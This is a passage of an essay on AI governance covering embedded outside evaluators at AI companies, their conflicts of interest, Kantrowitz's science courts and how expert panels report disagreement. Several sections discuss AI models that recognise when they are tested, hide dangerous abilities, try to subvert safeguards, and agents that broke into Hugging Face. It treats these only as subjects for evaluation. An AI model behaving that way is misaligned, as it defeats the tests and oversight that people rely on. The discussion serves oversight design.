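Employees of AI companies who ask for the means to slow down may simply be worried. They see new models before anyone else, and some joined these companies because they thought the technology was dangerous and wanted cautious people to build it. An employee who expects rivals to race ahead if one company slows down alone can still support a limit on everyone, since it would leave the employer's market position about the same.

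A less flattering explanation is that regulation protects companies already in the lead. A frontier developer can easily afford a $10 million licence, but the cost may ruin a new competitor, which is why Andreessen suspects the motives of people who call for rules. This explanation fits the strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act less well, because they would spare small companies. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it also stopped others from catching up.

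Signing a letter also takes little effort and may win the respect of colleagues. Leaving a job to express the same opinion is a greater sacrifice. Researchers have left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

The letter is good evidence that company experts don't always argue for their employers' profits, but it is weak evidence about the average employee, because the signatories chose to sign. It also doesn't rule out a milder bias. Even with the bias in the example with odds of 1.49, members tied to the sponsor would have voted against the sponsor almost a third of the time.

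### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon afterward promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators are meant to combine a company's knowledge with an outsider's independence.

Anthropic was the first AI company to fully implement employee-level access for outside evaluators. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.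 Other groups have more limited arrangements. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced limited engagements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Transluce has a six-week engagement and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to subvert their own safeguards.

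OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo's team may talk to in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before the conversation goes far, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves individual team members.

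OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A company has some reason to start with a narrow trial, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Whoever is right, the remaining employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

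#### Dependence without payment

The clearest evidence that access can influence an evaluator comes from two evaluators, METR and Redwood, which spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped some drafting and editing decisions. Neither group would have gained money from a milder report. They wanted companies to keep giving outsiders access, an interest most people would consider public-spirited.

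This dependence doesn't always lead to favourable reviews. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that a staff survey the company relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk. This unfavourable review did not end the relationship, as Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

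The companies have worried instead that evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave each evaluator with a single company to please, the kind of tie that Pham-Kanter linked to bias. METR partly avoids this trade-off by keeping its embedded staff's work at Anthropic secret from its other researchers, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains.

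### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, so Anthropic may be following its own rule. But a group of evaluators asked in a public letter that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, have signed the letter.

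Goodfire also has a potential conflict of interest. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but owners who might later change their minds would still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Audit laws can turn a company's promise into a legal duty, but that alone doesn't make the auditor independent. As with the voluntary schemes, the new laws in California and Illinois raise the questions of who chooses the auditor and who pays. If the company does both, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please it. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would reduce this problem, although each company would still hire its own. The signatories of the White House accord are also hiring their own auditors,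 who don't need a licence.

A government could instead charge the companies a fee and assign the auditors itself. Auditors then couldn't win more work by writing favorable reports. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR itself.

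Having an agency assign auditors also has drawbacks. Only a handful of small groups can do this work, so an agency that assigned them in rotation might send biosecurity specialists to examine a training run. The agency would also need to know enough to tell good auditors from bad ones, and agencies are short of that knowledge.

### Evidence that comes from the developers

An expert with no ties to any company may still have to rely on what companies report. The UN panel has warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, and its *Preliminary Report* calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic". Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, such as benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing.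 They ask how the panel corrected for the source of this evidence.

The panel had little choice but to include this evidence, since nobody else has measured some of these models. The likely direction of the bias also depends on the claim. Reports of low risk need the most checking because they help a company bring its product to market. A company's report of a break-in by its own AI agents is more believable because the admission is damaging. Claims of great capability are harder to interpret, because the same result can alarm regulators and attract investors.

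An expert body can partly address conflicts of interest by labelling each finding with who produced it and whether an outsider has replicated it. Readers could then see how much of the case for or against a rule comes from the companies. The label would not help when only one company has the model and no outsider has examined it.

### What each remedy costs

International scientific bodies handle members' interests in quite different ways, and Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel follow the most open model.

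| Remedy | Example | Main weakness | Competence it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published declarations | European Medicines Agency, with a searchable database | Misses hoped-for jobs and fixed views | People whose clients insist on secrecy |
| Disclosure before meetings and reports | World Health Organization | Works only if organisers act on it | Little |
| Confidential declarations that a committee reviews | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The public can't check the committee | Least |
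| Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision | FDA | Other members may share the absent member's views | The person who knows the product best |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | OpenAI's protocols for its assessors | Misses friendships and beliefs | Up-to-date knowledge |
| Public salaries | Government testing institutes | Staff may still want a company job later | People who won't accept lower pay |

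Disclosure preserves the most expertise because it excludes nobody, but it leaves conflicts of interest in place. It lets others decide how far to discount what a member says, which helps a rival expert more than a minister who can't judge the right amount. Tucker and colleagues would therefore add a standing committee with the power to make members step aside.

Experts who recuse themselves are harder to replace in AI than in medicine. A drug panel that loses a cardiologist can usually find another, but very few people have trained a frontier model, and nearly all of them work or have worked for a handful of companies. According to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the FDA lets members with conflicts take part when its need for their expertise outweighs its concern about the conflict. Many FDA advisers thought this sensible. McComas et al. (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*,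 found that many of them were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. The advisers were judging people like themselves, so they had a stake in the question too.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its rules for assessors, but these become less useful as AI changes. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow 11 to 64 times during a two-year wait. Someone who left a company at the start of that wait would still understand how researchers train and test models, but would know little about what the newest ones could do. A wait of a few months would preserve more of that knowledge but give the former employer more influence.

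Paying experts public salaries is the most direct way to reduce their dependence on company money, but it costs taxpayers more than disclosure rules do. A government that paid far less than the companies would tend to attract people who care strongly about the work, and in AI safety those are often people who are worried about AI risk. It could also lose its best testers to the companies after a year or two. Higher pay would help with both problems, as would a cooling-off period for staff who leave, although some good candidates would turn down a job that restricted where they could work next.

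A panel can also let company experts present evidence and answer questions but leave the vote to members without financial ties. This would keep most of the expertise the panel would lose if company experts recused themselves, provided the voting members knew enough to notice when a company expert had left something out.

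## Science courts and other adversarial procedures

A panel that lets company experts give evidence needs someone who will notice what they leave out. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed giving that job to scientists on the other side of the dispute. The two sides would question each other in public, and scientists with no part in the dispute would rule only on the facts. The idea became known as a "science court", a journalist's nickname that Kantrowitz never liked.

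### Kantrowitz's proposal

Kantrowitz was concerned with decisions that mix scientific questions with moral or political ones and must be made before scientists agree. Governments usually gave the scientific questions to an advisory committee. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he thought this was a poor method because committee members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability.

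Scientists who spoke out on their own served the public no better. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who joined Kantrowitz's project after independently thinking of a similar procedure, recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power, and that on another day hundreds signed one in favour. Open letters about AI leave readers in much the same position, since a list of signatures doesn't show which claims would survive questioning.

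In 1976 a task force set up by President Gerald Ford's administration, with Kantrowitz in the chair, worked out the details. The law professor Thomas Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes much of its report. Together with the accounts by Jurs and Mazur, it gives this sequence:

1. Interested groups offer to argue one side of a dispute. The court picks an advocate for each side, much as a government agency picks contractors.
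2. Scientific agencies choose the judges, who are established scientists from fields next to the disputed one. Nobody who does research on the disputed question, or who has an evident bias, may serve.
3. A referee, who is a scientist advised by a lawyer, runs the proceedings and keeps questions of policy out of them.
4. Each side writes down the factual claims it relies on, and the other side accepts or challenges each one.
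5. The advocates defend the challenged claims at a public hearing and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish a report. It lists the claims that both sides accept, rules on the others where the evidence allows, and says where it doesn't. The judges may also suggest research that would help.
7. Politicians decide what to do.

Kantrowitz thought this procedure dealt with disagreement among experts in a way that committees could not. A rival scientist can see weak points in an argument that a minister would miss, and has an incentive to point them out. Separating facts from policy was meant to stop scientists from presenting their political preferences as expertise, and to stop politicians from using science to avoid responsibility for their decisions. The task force had "no illusions" that the procedure would arrive at the truth, but hoped it would give governments a defensible account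 of the evidence when they had to decide quickly. Martin (1977) adds in *Proposed "Science Court"* that each finding would stand only until new evidence arrived.

### Trials and near-trials

The idea gained support quickly. About 250 people attended a meeting on it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the idea's most famous critic, ended up endorsing a trial there. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations supported a trial, and both candidates in the presidential election had approved of the idea in principle. The White House lost interest after Jimmy Carter replaced Ford. Kantrowitz concluded that elected officials didn't want an institution that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked.

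Scientific institutions can dislike public scrutiny too. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that committees of the National Academy of Sciences had to follow the law on open advisory committees when they advised the government. Thomas Field notes that Congress passed a bill within four days to exempt them.

#### The Minnesota power line

The best chance to fully test a science court came in western Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. The state's new governor suggested one in early 1977. A mediator opened talks between the utilities and their opponents, but the two sides never agreed on terms, and the plan had failed by the spring of 1978. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) explains that the farmers saw a court made up only of scientists, ruling only on facts, as a ploy to give power to unelected experts.

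Supporters of the court blamed the timing, since the dispute was already far advanced. That may be part of the explanation, but the farmers had reason to refuse at any stage. A ruling on whether the line endangered health would not have settled whether a utility should be able to build it across their land, and a finding of no danger would have weakened their position.

Mazur got further in New York State, where people were also arguing over power lines. Two scientists, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, claimed that the lines' electromagnetic fields were hazardous. At Mazur's request, they listed their factual claims. He sent the list to scientists who supported the lines, and they replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found it much improved. The two sides had been involved in the controversy for three years with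 virtually no direct contact, and one discovered that it had misunderstood the other's position. Mazur stopped there, without holding a hearing or appointing judges.

Kantrowitz held small hearings at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dartmouth College on the chemical leaks at Love Canal in New York State and on missile defence. Mazur noticed that the disputes left at the end of such exercises were always ones that nobody could settle with existing data. Judges would have to write "not answerable with the current state of knowledge" again and again, so he decided that the court didn't need judges. Instead, a referee would help the two sides list what they agreed on and, in a shorter list, what they didn't.

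Nicholas Carlini played roughly this role for AI when he drafted the joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team.

#### The aspartame board

Federal regulators did hold one hearing that ended in a scientific verdict. The FDA had approved the sweetener aspartame in 1974 but suspended the approval after critics raised safety concerns. In 1980 it put the dispute to a public board of inquiry made up of three outside scientists. The board rejected the claim that aspartame in normal amounts would cause brain damage. It was less sure whether aspartame caused brain tumours in rats, and it advised against approval until researchers had studied the question further.

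In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, read the rat studies differently and approved aspartame for use in dry foods. The hearing had partly succeeded by settling one claim and narrowing the dispute to another. But the law required reasonable certainty that an additive was harmless, and the rat data did not establish how much doubt was reasonable. Hayes could also overrule the board, as the head of an AI agency could overrule a science court that was only advisory.

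In *Which Scientist Do You Believe?* (1995), Thomas Field cites the FDA's boards of inquiry and a Canadian inquiry into the weedkiller alachlor as procedures similar to a science court. He judges that they went ahead "if not with great success, at least without dire consequences".

#### Global warming and the World Bank

In December 1995 the Federation of American Scientists held a two-day retreat for the World Bank, which wanted to know whether its lending should reflect the damage done by greenhouse gases. According to the Federation's newsletter, FAS (1996), the guests included well-known sceptics such as Richard Lindzen and Patrick Michaels. The two assessors the Bank chose to sum up advised it to rely mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and similar assessments, and not on the views of the people at the retreat, who were too few to be representative. One of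 the assessors, Robert Watson, had helped lead the IPCC's work.

The geographer Robert Kates took part, and he is probably describing this exercise in *Science Court*, a letter to The Scientist. He writes that he had thought Kantrowitz's idea worth trying but came away "much discouraged" from a court that the Federation had organised for the World Bank. He complains of its "litigious, adversarial nature".

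The assessors' advice addresses a weakness of two-sided hearings, which can make a small minority look like half the field. They could correct for it because a large international assessment already existed and most climate scientists supported it. Experts have no majority estimate for loss of control of AI, so judges in a hearing on it could not make the same correction, but a hearing with two equal sides would also distort the state of opinion much less.

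### What critics objected to

#### Facts that depend on values

The physicist Barry Casper argued in 1976 that even choosing which scientific questions are significant takes political judgement. Mazur calls this objection a red herring. In the hearings he knew, people could discuss whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made residents ill without discussing what the government should do for them.

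Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, discusses a harder case, the study of substances that may cause cancer. Inductive risk, which Fjørtoft illustrated with food additives, arises here too. The same study can count as positive or negative depending on how strong a result must be to be called significant, and a health agency may have reason to accept weaker results than researchers do. Cranor suspects that if opposing scientists had to leave out all such judgements, they might agree only on the number of tumours in each group of animals, which would be of little use to a minister.

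Mazur accepts that values both sides share cause no trouble in the discussion. But the two sides of the AI debate disagree about how bad it would be to block a harmless model compared with releasing a dangerous one, and that judgment determines how much evidence to require. Judges could avoid taking a side by reporting how often a test errs in each direction and leaving politicians to weigh the errors. This works only where somebody can measure both error rates.

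#### False certainty

Opponents in the 1970s compared the science court to the Church's trial of Galileo. The biologist Barry Commoner called it an "ominous" threat to free discussion of science. Jurs summarises other critics, who expected readers to ignore the qualifications in its findings and feared that researchers on the losing side would lose funding.

The task force had tried to prevent this by having the judges say what remained unknown, and Mazur's version removes the verdict. Neither measure controls what happens after publication. If judges found that current tests reliably detect hidden abilities in today's models, a company could quote that finding a year later as if it applied to a far more capable model. An expiry date on each finding would help.

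#### Advocates and judges

Critics also said that advocates try to win instead of looking for the truth. That worry is strongest when the audience can't tell a good argument from a clever one. Scientists acting as judges should be better at this than a lay jury, and exchanging written claims before the hearing removes some of the rhetoric. Mazur reports that the university hearings felt like seminars, but nobody's livelihood depended on them.

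Science courts still face the problem of who appoints the experts, because someone has to choose the judges. Richard Talbott argued that anyone competent to understand a technical dispute has probably already formed a view of it. Kantrowitz's answer was to take judges from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had not defended a position. Thomas Field's 1995 paper goes further and proposes running the court like an arbitration, with the advocates choosing the panel. If each side in an AI dispute picked one judge and those two had to agree on a third, neither the government nor one camp could choose the whole panel. The appointment problem would then be limited to the third judge, who would have the deciding vote.

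He also warns that it is hard to say who represents the public in such a forum. A hearing between Yampolskiy and LeCun would leave out people who care most about discrimination or surveillance.

#### Delay and refusal

Trial-like hearings can be slow. Thomas Field cites an FDA hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts, which lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript. Even a one-year inquiry into AI models would probably rule on systems that companies had already replaced. Kantrowitz's court need not be that slow, since the World Bank retreat took two days, but lawyers would have a reason to slow it down if a valuable product depended on the result.

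Getting both sides to take part is a more serious problem. In every case Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be persuaded. A developer that can already release its models has little to gain from a public cross-examination of its tests. A legislature could change this by requiring developers to take part before they release a model above some threshold, or by letting the judges rule on the other side's evidence alone if a developer stays away.

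### A hearing on hidden abilities

The procedure would suit some questions about AI fairly well. One is whether the tests that companies and governments now run would detect a model that hides a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The referee would exclude the question of whether the law should require companies to run those tests, because that is a matter of policy.

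The judges could include a statistician and a computer security specialist. A psychologist who studies malingering would also be useful, because clinicians have long had to work out whether a patient is doing badly on purpose. For example, someone who scores far below chance on a test with two possible answers to each question probably knows the right ones.

The exchange of statements would come next. "Tests can't be trusted" is as vague as the first list of power-line claims, so the advocates would have to rewrite it. They might end up with four claims:

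| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Models can often tell when people are testing them | The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached this conclusion | Probably nobody, so both sides accept it |
| Testers find most abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden | Experiments in which researchers train a model to fail unless it sees a password | A model that learned to hide an ability unaided might do it differently |
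| Extra training on a task brings out a hidden ability | Models that recover their full performance after a few correct examples | Testers may lack correct examples for the most dangerous tasks |
| Several tests together miss almost nothing | Each test looks for a different sign | One cause may defeat all of them |

Cross-examination would be most useful on the last claim. Suppose a developer uses three tests, each of which misses a hidden ability 10 per cent of the time. Its advocate multiplies the three figures and says the chance of all three missing it is 0.1 per cent. The other side asks whether the misses are independent. If a model that recognises one test usually recognises all three, the chance could be close to 10 per cent.

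British courts failed to catch the same mistake in a murder case. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) describes the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself, which ignored any genetic or environmental cause the brothers might have shared. The lawyers and judges didn't notice, and Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction. A statistician allowed to question the paediatrician would probably have raised the point quickly.

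#### A possible finding

Suppose researchers train 20 models to hide an ability and leave 20 others alone. Testers who don't know which is which flag 17 of the first group and 4 of the second. The judges could find that the tests catch about 85 per cent of models with hidden abilities and wrongly flag about 20 per cent of the others. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 62 to 97 per cent, and the true false-alarm rate from 6 to 44 per cent.

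They could add that they make no finding about much more capable models, because nobody has tested one, and recommend repeating the experiment on each new generation. The report would give every camp something it could use. But what each camp concluded about a particular model would still depend on what it believed beforehand:

| Belief that the model hides a dangerous ability | If it passes | If the testers flag it |
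|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 50% | 16% | 81% |

If the government blocks any model with more than a 5 per cent chance of hiding such an ability, then whatever the testers found, someone who starts at 1 per cent would release this one and someone who starts at 50 per cent would block it. The test result would change the decision only for the person in the middle. People on either side could accept the judges' whole report and still disagree about the release.

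Better tests would change that. If they caught 99 per cent of hidden abilities and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest models, a flag would raise the sceptic's estimate that a model was hiding abilities to 50 per cent, and a pass would lower the pessimist's to 1 per cent. At this stage, the judges' advice on research might therefore be more useful than their ruling.

### A question the court could not answer

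The judges can measure a test's error rates by running it on models whose secrets they know, but they have no equivalent experiment for the total chance that AI will cause human extinction. The advocates would not get past the exchange of statements, because they could not turn "the chance is 20 per cent" into a claim that either side could check. The chance depends on how capable AI becomes, whether companies act on warnings and how governments respond, and each of those questions would need its own hearing with judges from different fields.

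A science court could suitably take up some of the smaller questions, but the answers might do little to resolve the overall disagreement. In the 2023 project that paired sceptics with worried experts, the best question the organisers found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical pair. If the judges gave a single figure anyway, it would mostly depend on which judges the court had picked.

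The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in 1972 that scientists should recognise the limits of their specialised knowledge, and he thought the moral and political parts of a dispute lay beyond them. Jurs notes that Weinberg recommended adversarial debate for those parts. Kantrowitz adopted adversarial debate but confined it to questions of fact.

### Citizens on the bench

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would keep Kantrowitz's opposing scientists but reject his strict division between facts and values, and she would replace the scientist-judges with a jury of citizens (Pamuk 2022, *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"*). The organisers would choose the jurors at random and ask them a policy question, such as whether a country should have a strict or a looser lockdown. After watching the scientists question each other, the jury would pick one of the two positions. Its advice would not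 bind the government.

Pamuk's main example is the advice on masks in early 2020. In *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), an interview with Undark, she says that senior American health officials presented a united front against wearing masks while scientists were still debating the evidence, which made people distrust the officials when they changed their minds that April. She accepts that open disagreement might lead people to ignore scientists, but says it also shows people how far the disagreement extends. An audience watching a debate about AI would soon see that the camps disagree about superintelligence but both want independent auditors.

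Choosing jurors at random avoids the worst of the appointment problem, but somebody still has to pick the scientists and write the question. If the organisers offer only a ban or no rules at all, jurors who would prefer licensing can't choose it. Pamuk would give citizens more say over the agenda, which would help. Citizens would also need to know some science, and she agrees that better scientific literacy is critical to the plan.

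Juries are small, so chance also affects their verdicts. If 55 per cent of the public would support a rule after hearing the arguments, a randomly chosen jury of 15, voting independently, would back it only about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 jurors, that rises to about 84 per cent. Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science*, a review of Pamuk's book, adds that many jurors would arrive with preconceptions and that legislators could ignore the verdict. That freedom may make the court easier to accept, since the Minnesota farmers objected to handing power to unelected experts.

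Jurs proposes that Congress create a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction, with expert judges, for the most complex scientific lawsuits. In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of scientific evidence themselves, where many had previously asked only whether scientists in the field accepted it. Jurs argues that this change makes expert judges more necessary.

A court like this would decide cases between parties rather than advise governments, so it would probably enter an AI dispute only after a regulator had acted. If a developer sued over a blocked release, judges with scientific training could examine the agency's claims about its tests, whereas an ordinary court might check little more than the agency's procedures. The president nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them, and they normally serve for life. This would slow any attempt to pack the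 court with one camp, but it could also leave judges with outdated knowledge of AI on the bench for decades.

### Whether people would accept such a court

Sevier thinks earlier proposals failed because their designers cared about accuracy and neglected legitimacy. He argues that people accept a court if they believe it gets the facts right and gives them a voice, and he tested this in a series of psychological experiments on civil and criminal disputes. His redesigned court combines adversarial procedures, in which the parties present their own cases, with inquisitorial ones, in which the court does more of the investigating. The litigants in his experiments significantly preferred it to other ways of protecting the integrity of scientific evidence and rated it higher on both accuracy and legitimacy.

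The results fit what happened in Minnesota, where the court offered the farmers a ruling on the facts but little say in the rest of the dispute. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Sevier measured how accurate people thought the court was, which may differ from how accurate it would be, and because lawsuits over scientific evidence are more familiar than disputes over superintelligence.

Ellad Tadmor, a professor of aerospace engineering, has run a small version of the citizens' court as a course at the University of Minnesota since 2018. Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* describes how his students research both sides of a question and argue it before a jury of local volunteers. One juror at a 2019 trial about nuclear power trusted what he heard because he saw the students as impartial. Jurors might not see the experts who could argue the case about hidden abilities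 that way, because nearly all of them work for an AI company, depend on one for access or have published a view on the risk.

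## How expert bodies report internal disagreement

Most expert bodies never hold public hearings. Their members debate in private and then publish a document, so outsiders learn about disagreements only from what the writers chose to include. How the writers report these disagreements can change what a government does with the advice.

Disagreement within a panel is different from disagreement in its field. A panel whose members think alike can still write a fair account of a dispute among other researchers, and a divided panel can publish a report that sounds unanimous.

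### Five ways to report a divided panel

| Form | What a reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | What all or nearly all members could accept | How many had doubts, and what they would have written instead |
| Graded confidence | How strong the members think the evidence is | Whether "medium" means that everyone is fairly sure or that half are certain and half are not |
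| Published range | How far apart the members are | Who gave which estimate, and often why |
| Signed minority report | Who dissents, and their reasons | How many others sympathised but did not sign |
| Recorded votes | The size of the majority and who was in it | How strongly members held their views |

Consensus reports tend to leave out whatever their members cannot agree how to quantify. In 2007 the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. These figures excluded any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because published research gave no agreed basis for estimating it. The IPCC said so and warned that larger rises were possible. But its previous report had projected a rise of up to 88 centimetres, so a planner who looked only at the numbers could have concluded that the danger had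 shrunk. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out or play down. In 2021 the IPCC separately described one such possibility, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It had low confidence in this outcome but could not rule it out.

"Low confidence" comes from a scale that the IPCC bases on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement among experts. The IPCC uses separate terms for probability, such as "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested sentences from the 2007 report on members of the public, many took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability, even when they could look up the definition.

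Since 2012, the Federal Reserve has shown disagreement among its policymakers by publishing their interest-rate projections as unnamed dots on a chart. Readers can spot an outlier, but the chart doesn't identify the policymaker who could explain it.

A signed statement lets a member explain the disagreement. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, threatened to take his name off its report unless it printed his own account as an appendix. He wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

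Recorded votes make it clear when a government ignores its advisers. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether a single positive trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three of the advisers resigned.

A vote can also hide how much thought members gave it. The European Union's *Rules of procedure* (2025) require its scientific panel on AI to have rules on voting, including a "silence procedure", which normally means that a text passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Outsiders can't tell whether members who didn't object agreed with the text or never read it.

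### Two documents from the same panel

The seven experts in the earlier example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Suppose a minister asks them about licensing, which costs 10 units and would halve the chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000 units.

The panel first tries to write a consensus text. The member at 40 per cent suggests "a serious danger", but the member at 0.1 per cent won't sign it. The member at 40 per cent then rejects "a remote possibility" as too weak. They settle on "catastrophe cannot be ruled out", which all seven believe. A minister who takes that to mean about 0.5 per cent would expect licensing to save 2.5 units and would reject it. The minister might still make companies report serious incidents, at a cost of 0.1 units.

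If the panel published its seven estimates instead, the minister would see a median of 3 per cent. Licensing would then save 15 units and be worth its cost, so the minister would choose a different rule even though no expert had changed their mind.

The range can also mislead. The two highest estimates pull the mean up to 10.7 per cent, so a minister who used the mean would expect the rule to save 53 units and would pay 52 for it. Five of the seven experts would think that too expensive.

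### Whether a panel should aim for consensus

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, John Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010) argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. They hold that a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion that produced it, and that a minority the others can't simply dismiss improves that discussion. If the public trusts only unanimous panels, members have a reason to hide their doubts, and the public gets less accurate information about how far they agree.

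Beatty and Moore's "Should We Aim for Consensus?" recommends "deliberative acceptance". A panel's members agree to let a position stand as the group's because they think the discussion was good enough to justify it, even though some of them still disagree. A dissenter who accepts the outcome this way tells the public that the majority listened. The panel can then give one answer and also report the split.

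This approach works only if the minority thinks the discussion was fair. Members who thought the chair had picked the topics to suit one camp would have no reason to accept the result. The approach also offers a minister no guidance on how much weight to give a divided panel's answer.

In *The Parliament of the Experts* (2009), the law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that on matters of fact, causation and prediction, the majority of an expert panel will on average judge better than the head of a government agency. He concludes that an agency should have to follow a clear majority unless it has what he calls a second-order reason. This is a reason to distrust the panel's vote, such as a bias its members share, rather than a different reading of the science.

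Part of his case rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about how majorities of fairly reliable, independent voters outperform individuals. Suppose the UN panel's 40 members voted 24 to 16 that a certain safeguard works, and each member is right 60 per cent of the time. Every vote on the winning side multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and every vote on the other side divides them by 1.5. With a margin of eight votes, the odds are:

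1.5^8 ≈ 26 to 1

A minister who started out undecided should now be 96 per cent sure that the safeguard works. A vote of 8 to 0 would be equally strong evidence, because only the margin matters.

The result depends heavily on the members voting independently. If the 40 members formed ten groups of four, and each group always voted together, the vote would amount to 6 against 4 and the minister should be only 69 per cent sure. If the members did vote independently but were each right just 45 per cent of the time, which is possible on a question nobody has faced before, the majority would have only a 17 per cent chance of being right. AI experts fall into camps, so an agency could easily find a second-order reason to reject a vote on loss of control, but it would be much harder to find one for rejecting a vote on whether a test had been run properly.

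Vermeule's rule also requires a vote. A minister who reads only that a panel reached "broad consensus" can't work out the margin.

### The UN panel's broad consensus

The UN's scientific panel on AI describes its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". But the UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel calls for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, and doesn't mention consensus or disagreement.

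The resolution doesn't explain how the members should settle their differences either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. The UN panel has to write its own rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC an assembly of all the member governments decides them. The panel's members work mostly online and published their first report less than four months after their first meeting.

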